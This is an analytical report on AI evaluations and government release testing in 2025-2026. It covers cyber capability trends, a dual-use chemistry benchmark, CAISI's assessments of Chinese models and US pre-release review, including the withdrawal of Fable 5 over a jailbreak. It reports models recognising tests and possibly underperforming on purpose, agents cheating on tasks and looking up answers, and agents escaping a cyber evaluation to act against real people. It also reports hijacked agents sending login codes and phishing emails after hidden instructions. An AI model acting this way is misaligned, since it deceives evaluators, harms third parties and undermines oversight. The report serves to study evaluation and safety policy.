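AISI once estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to the news site tokenfeed. Researchers usually base such estimates on the length of task that a model can complete, measured in human working time. If the doubling time is *d* months, that length grows in a year by a factor of

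2^(12/*d*)

Doubling every eight months multiplies the total by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. A company that reviews its defences once a year would therefore face roughly twice as much progress between reviews as the older, eight-month estimate implied.

Even the newer estimate soon looked too low. In May, The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had risen far above AISI's earlier trends. AISI's test environment had also become too easy to measure their limits, which makes forecasting harder. If a model can solve every task up to 20 hours long, testers know that its limit is at least 20 hours, but it could be 30 or 300. Testers can use a harder range to measure stronger models, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and never solved Zero Energy, but these results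 don't show how much harder Zero Energy is.

AISI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and in its 2025 tests the lag was six to ten months. It later found a smaller lag, based on frontier progress up to February 2026, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder put the lag at about seven months in another comparison, which used The Last Ones.

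The seven-month figure would help defenders plan. If it applied to Zero Energy, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about June 2027 and remove its safeguards. A test with the safeguards off would then measure what ordinary attackers' tools can do. Cost would also be less of an obstacle, since a 100-million-token test on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the cheapest open model that The Decoder lists.

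### DualChem

Chemistry is harder to test than hacking, because nobody can let a model make a poison to see whether it succeeds. The data company Scale AI and CAISI used written questions instead. DualChem, which Scale described in October 2026, was the first result of a research agreement the two signed in February 2025. Scale's staff did the evaluation, and CAISI and other government experts helped decide what it should cover.

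DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including how to design, make and purify molecules. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. Chemistry experts wrote them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that more than 30 frontier models answered about 50% correctly on average, and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between a typical model and the best ones.

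Scale also measured uplift. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. Sehwag, who led the research, said one aim was to learn how much a novice could gain, but these people were not novices. People using a model scored no better than the average model alone, and much worse than the best models. They may have used weaker models or rejected good advice, and people with better models or more practice might gain more.

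To make the chemical, a would-be attacker with a correct written answer still needs materials, equipment and the skill to notice when something has gone wrong. DualChem doesn't measure whether a model helps with these in a laboratory, so it is better suited to comparing models than to estimating the chance of an attack.

Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering is not always a mistake, since a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemists. A safety official should worry more that the models' ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A developer could not rely on a model's own judgement to pick out the few questions it should refuse.

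Scale keeps the questions secret, which protects the scores but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. Scale also has a commercial interest in the method. In an interview for FedScoop's article on the launch, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, offered to build similar tests in any field the government wanted.

For now, DualChem tests models but does not determine whether they are released. The government chose chemistry for national-security reasons, and Scale hopes that agencies will use the test to assess the risk of new models. Fenkell said the government should interpret the results and make any policy decisions. At the launch, Scale did not cite any decision that the scores had changed.

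### When a model suspects a test

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report found that models recognise tests more often than they used to.

A model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would, but its suspicion weakens the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour, but the model suspects a test in 900 of them. Testers would normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If suspicion always makes the model behave well, only the other 100 scenarios count, and the limit rises to about 3%. Even this could be too low, because testers usually learn of a suspicion only when the model writes it down. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the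 institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so such signs may become harder to find.

This problem affects capability evaluations less, at least when the model succeeds. A model that recognised Zero Energy as a test might have done badly on purpose, but recognising the test would not have given it the skill to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have been deliberate, although a lack of ability is a simpler explanation.

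The problem is more serious for treaty verification and release gating, because officials may want to rely on the absence of bad behaviour in both. Making tests look more like ordinary work and monitoring models after release would help, but neither would let testers prove that a model had not suspected it was being tested.

### When an agent takes an unintended route

Agents can also score well by cheating, and CAISI has published a research post on the problem. Testers who find cheating in an agent's logs still have to decide what the score means.

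Suppose an agent gets credit for 60 of 100 tasks, and the records show that it took a shortcut in 15 of them. Its success rate without shortcuts is probably between 45% and 60%, because it might have solved some of those 15 properly. Testers could narrow the range by closing the shortcuts and repeating the test, but they may not have time before a release.

Using an unintended route in a hacking test can be evidence of skill. The models tested on Zero Energy exploited AISI's router error, as a real attacker would exploit a company's mistakes. But the extra access made the test easier than its design suggests, so AISI was right to publish the error along with the scores.

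An unintended route is much more dangerous when it leads out of the test. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means.

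AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, a more abrupt change to its own work than any planned test result led to in 2026. It then tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. With support from the NCSC, it was ready to resume most testing by the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

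When the new controls deny an agent the internet access that a real attacker would have, its failure gives testers even less reason to conclude that the attacker would fail too. To recover the lost evidence, testers would have to build realistic enough copies of the websites and services an attacker might use that the agent does not recognise the test.

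## American government tests of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones, as its mandate requires. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it released at least five such assessments, one jointly with AISI. Most of the Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without their makers' permission.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The security tests measure how vulnerable models are to hijacking and jailbreaks. Hijacking means taking control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

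| Chinese models and date of publication | Main American models | Tests | Estimated gap | Security and censorship findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | None in months; best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 8 benchmarks and a censorship test | None in months; behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English |
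| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months | None published |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | 9 benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguard tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | Resisted known hijacking attacks; helped write software exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with AISI | Leading closed models | Cyber tests only | None in months; wide gap on the hardest exploits | Safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work |

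### The first DeepSeek report

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks in the September 2025 report measured performance. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. CAISI reprinted many of the scores when it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are some of them, as percentages of tasks solved:

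| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
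| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The gap is large in hacking but very small in general knowledge. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that anyone could download, on six of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reprinted, though gpt-oss is much smaller.

GPT-5's Cybench score needs a small correction. NIST reported that CAISI later searched its records for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up an answer online, and none involving a DeepSeek model. Cybench has 40 tasks, so removing those answers would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points, and it would still be far ahead.

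**Cost.** DeepSeek was known for low prices, but a low-priced model can still be expensive to use if it needs more words or attempts to finish a task. CAISI therefore compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance. An American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's model on average across the 13 performance benchmarks.

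CAISI's hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and other settings in which an agent has tools such as email. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains a hidden order to send the user's login code to a stranger. The testers record whether the agent obeys the hidden order. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such orders 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malicious software in the simulation.

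A ratio like this can change a lot when the smaller number changes slightly. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in tests of one attack, R1 tried to send out login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models. If the American rate fell to 2%, the ratio would double even though DeepSeek's model was no worse, so a company choosing a model needs to know the 37% rate itself.

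With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. This difference is too large to be due to chance or a few badly chosen questions.

**State narratives.** CAISI wrote its own set of politically sensitive questions and counted how often models' answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap between languages was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the question set by then, so the Kimi and DeepSeek figures are not directly comparable.

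CAISI also measured adoption and found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Security flaws matter more in a widely used model, but download counts don't show how many people went on to build anything with the models.

The results were soon out of date. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had released V3.2 the same week.

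### From test scores to months

By 2026 CAISI was expressing the gap in months. It adapted a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version the models are the students. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

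A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded scores. This works even if the models haven't all taken the same tests. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

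The last step is to find when American models passed the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If *S* is the best American score, *C* the Chinese score, and *g* the number of points American models gain each month, the lag is roughly

*L* = (*S* − *C*) / *g*

A gain of 460 points in eight months is about 58 points a month. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way, or about half a month's gain at that rate. CAISI's own calculation is more elaborate because it fits trend lines to many models, but this simpler version shows how sensitive the result is to errors in the score.

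An eight-month lag also does not mean that Chinese models will reach today's American level in eight months. If they gained only 40 points a month, they would need nearly a year to close a 460-point gap.

### What can move the estimate

The choice of benchmarks matters far more than the statistical error. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind.

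CAISI has the better case here. It committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used unpublished tasks. One of these, PortBench, tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest, which was too easy to separate them. Models may also have seen public questions in training.

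Even when the tests are careful, CAISI's overall results depend on which subjects it includes, because it gives each one equal weight, whatever its importance to national security. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. That gap is two months smaller than V4 Pro's, but the difference may reflect a change in tests. The GLM-5.2 scores omit the abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly and include a new hacking test that V4 Pro did not take. On PortBench, the two Chinese models' scores differed by less than the margin of error.

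The apparent gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, nine percentage points below Claude Opus 4.8 and 31 below GPT-5.5. An official could use accurate figures from the same row of the table to argue either that China is close or that it is far behind.

The cost comparison depends on a similar choice. For V4 Pro, CAISI looked for an American model that was about as capable and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new text that the model reads, but much less for text it has already processed. At the prices CAISI listed, a short question with 10,000 new tokens and a 1,000-token answer would cost 2.1 cents with V4 Pro and 1.2 cents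 with GPT-5.4 mini. A long agent task with 100,000 new tokens, five million repeated ones and 50,000 tokens of output would cost 42 cents with V4 Pro and 68 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

Elicitation, such as the choice of prompt and tools, can also change the estimated lag. On the rough figures above, one month corresponds to 58 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 1.4. If better tools raised V4 Pro's success rate on a typical task from 50% to 58% but didn't help the American models, the estimated gap would shrink by a month. CAISI saw an effect of about this size in mathematics, where GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt.

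CAISI tries to make its comparisons fair by giving every agent the same basic tools and token budget. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set up the Chinese models correctly. However, equal budgets can lead CAISI to underrate a model that would do much better with more tokens, which is a drawback for threat assessment.

The evidence about a new model can be thin, as it was for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. That month, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%,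 according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in a CAISI report a few weeks earlier, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

The result was clearer on the hardest part of ExploitBench, where K3 failed in all 41 tasks to make the engine run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3's true success rate on such tasks is therefore probably below about 7%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might explain the weakness.

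### Is the comparison fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford attacked the first report as a political document meant to protect American companies. He makes models without safety restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He argues that CAISI confused using DeepSeek's online service, which sends data to China, with running a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. The distinction is correct, and so is his point that the report contained no evidence of a backdoor. But CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself, so its hijacking results apply to downloaded copies. A hijacked agent with access to a company's email can send a password to a criminal even if it runs on the company's own computers. That is a good reason for caution, but because any attacker could exploit the defect, it is poor evidence of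 Chinese spying.

Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models. It did include gpt-oss, but he has a point about protection. A closed American service can have filters around the model, while someone who downloads a Chinese model gets only the model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 explains how it handled this:

| Type of test | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
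| Ability | Outer safeguards off | No outer safeguards added |
| Hijacking and harmful requests | Outer safeguards on, as customers get them | No outer safeguards added |

The models in both rows kept their refusal training. The second row is a fair comparison for a business deciding what to install, because it reflects what the business would get. It cannot show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, since the American filters may account for much of the difference. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service and warned that results there might differ.

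The first row suits threat assessment, but it slightly overstates how well the American models would perform for customers, because the public cannot buy those versions. The Chinese models' results on harmful requests are a lower limit on the danger, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

His criticism of secret benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders cannot check them, but the results for V4 Pro show why CAISI uses them. Other institutes can check the conclusions with their own tests, and AISI has done so. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow hacking tests, AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI had also matched the model's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6. AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and the later Opus 4.5, which also fits CAISI's estimate fairly well. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2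 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. This is not a fully independent replication, because AISI is a close partner of CAISI and wrote the testing software that CAISI uses, but AISI works for a different government and chose different tasks.

The mandate more clearly influences what CAISI looks for, and the narrative test follows directly from it. Hartford notes that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. A buyer in India or Brazil might want to know about both Chinese and American bias, and CAISI could test for both by asking every model the same questions about several governments.

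When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first report, he said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those tests cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. His overstatement gave foreign readers another reason, besides CAISI's role in promoting American standards, to discount even the sound findings.

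CAISI's later publications are more measured. The pages announcing the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 results carry no statement from a minister, and some of the findings favour the Chinese developers. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although the model resisted specially designed attacks less well than closed American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking had beaten GPT-5 in one mathematics contest. An office meant only to discredit Chinese models would probably have left these results out.

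The mixed findings on GLM-5.2 are also more useful than a general warning. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of its maker, Z.ai, signed the scientists' Beijing statement of 2024. The statement's red lines rule out AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. CAISI's tests do not show that GLM-5.2 crosses either line, but other signatories could use the results to ask Zhang specific questions.

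### Testing in China

Chinese officials could test American models in the same way, but they would have fewer to choose from. They can download gpt-oss and run it on their own machines. They could reach a closed model such as GPT-5.5 only through a service that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI would have no reason to switch off the safeguards for them as it did for CAISI. China's security agencies would probably keep the results secret, so they could be testing American models even if no Chinese assessments were published.

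The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is one of the state-linked bodies that do publish. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, a Chinese government research academy and the British Standards Institution. They present it as scholarly work that does not represent any country's position.

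Zeng and colleagues base their analysis of risk on existing academic and industry evaluations, records of incidents and expert opinion, and they exclude military uses. Unlike CAISI, which compares countries' models, they compare how well 24 countries are prepared to govern AI, using 22 indicators, and they warn readers not to treat the result as a ranking. Most countries had institutions in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

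Zeng and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. They also ask countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence.

Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start. CAISI and Beijing-AISI could each download GLM-5.2, confirm that their files were identical, and run an agreed set of tests without showing each other their best tools. If their scores differed, they would know that the difference came from the testing, not the model. This would be useful practice for treaty verification.

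## Release testing in practice in the United States and Europe in 2026

CAISI could download most of the Chinese models it tested, but it can test an American model before release only if the developer provides it. In 2026 the US government still called this arrangement voluntary but gave leading developers strong reasons not to refuse. The European Union wrote its testers' powers into law, although the officials who hold them prefer to settle matters by discussion.

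### From Mythos to an executive order

In April, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in the United States. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through its software-security initiative, Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that such a model could harm the financial sector. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

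On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, that staff from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement doesn't list the models or the results.

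The White House was already considering a stronger measure. That month the New York Times reported a plan for several agencies to review models before release, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director's office getting access first. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the plan would effectively require government approval for each release.

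President Trump reportedly dropped one version of the order in late May because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

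### How the order works

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government.

An American lab finishing a model that is very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on how well it does on the secret benchmark. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order seems to leave decisions about individual models to the director as well, so one agency would both set the standard and apply it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it significant that an intelligence agency would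 lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The lab and the government choose these partners together. A power company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its own network before attackers have anything similar.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a lab could follow the order and still take much longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

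Thirty days should be enough for automated hacking tests, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range in four days. The order doesn't require a laboratory trial with hundreds of volunteers, which would take far longer. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside the scheme.

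The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department contributes through the director of NIST, which includes CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and what resources they will have. It also warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

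The order's disclaimer of licensing covers only the section on frontier models. It stops officials from using that section as authority for a compulsory licence, but not from restricting a model under another law. A later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers and prevents companies from using the order as grounds to sue the government. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers against Anthropic.

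### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

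The rule applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

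The trigger was a test by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The government had learned of their report. Two accounts differ widely on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking ability of the more powerful version.

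Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same discovery as minor. The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says it gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If so, the bypass gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Officials may still have worried that it would also work on more dangerous requests.

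Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers who use Fable 5.

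CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the withdrawal harder to understand, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But this is Anthropic's summary of the findings, and without CAISI's results, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had reservations.

The dispute also showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a shared scale. It would score how much a method adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, officials would have to say which score they disputed,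 though some arguments would remain.

The legal basis was new too. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked this power. Mayer Brown accepts that worries about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic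 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, had asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

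About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI had expected a staged release, but not one so small or one in which the government approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the government's request as a short-term step but objected to making it the normal procedure. It argued that the delay kept the model from users including people who defend computer systems.

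OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. In the company's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

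CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, thirteen days later than OpenAI had planned. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

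Lutnick had already described the other case differently. When the controls on Anthropic's models ended, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. His remark is more accurate about that case than the White House's general denial, because Anthropic needed the department's permission.

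The next dispute was over who would choose the trusted partners. In July the administration launched "Gold Eagle", the clearinghouse the order had called for to coordinate the search for software flaws. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would also have the White House approve which companies get new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report relied on unnamed sources, and an official again insisted that any cooperation was voluntary.

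### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

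Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies may submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. This exemption means the framework does little about Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Some experts told Axios that it could help Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. An American company whose closed model might face government review would be competing with downloadable models that are exempt from it.

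Secrecy also affects competition between American companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company might not know how much hacking ability would make its model "covered", or how long to allow for testing. It could ask the government, but only after building a model that might be covered. Publishing the procedure would solve much of this problem without revealing the classified questions, and help the public judge whether to trust the procedure.

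### Has a government test changed a release?

No published result from a government test is known to have stopped or changed the release of an American frontier model in 2026. Government decisions changed two releases, but it is uncertain how much government tests contributed.

In Anthropic's case, the first known evidence came from Amazon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI. This suggests that CAISI contributed to the evaluation, but S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing gives no test result or date. CAISI may have tested the model before the letter, or Kessler may have been describing the usual division of work.

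CAISI's later tests may have helped Fable 5 return. For GPT-5.6, officials asked for limits before CAISI did additional testing. Those tests might have reassured officials, or officials might have approved a wider release anyway, since OpenAI had said from the start that it expected one within weeks. A published account of the tests, with the dangerous details removed, could show which happened.

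CAISI may have had more influence in less visible ways. NIST says the agreements encourage voluntary improvements to products, and OpenAI made one in 2025 when it quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent. A developer who fixes a flaw during testing doesn't need to cancel the launch, so testing can have an effect without blocking any releases.

### Voluntary in law, hard to refuse in practice

At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. His answer is the best evidence that participation had become compulsory in practice, because his bureau enforces export controls.

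A lab does not need to expect certain punishment for the threat to work. Suppose cooperating delays a release by *c* days, while a forced withdrawal would last *d* days and each of those days would do *k* times as much damage as a day of delay. Let *q* be the amount by which cooperation reduces the chance of a withdrawal. Cooperating is the cheaper choice when

*q* > *c* / (*kd*)

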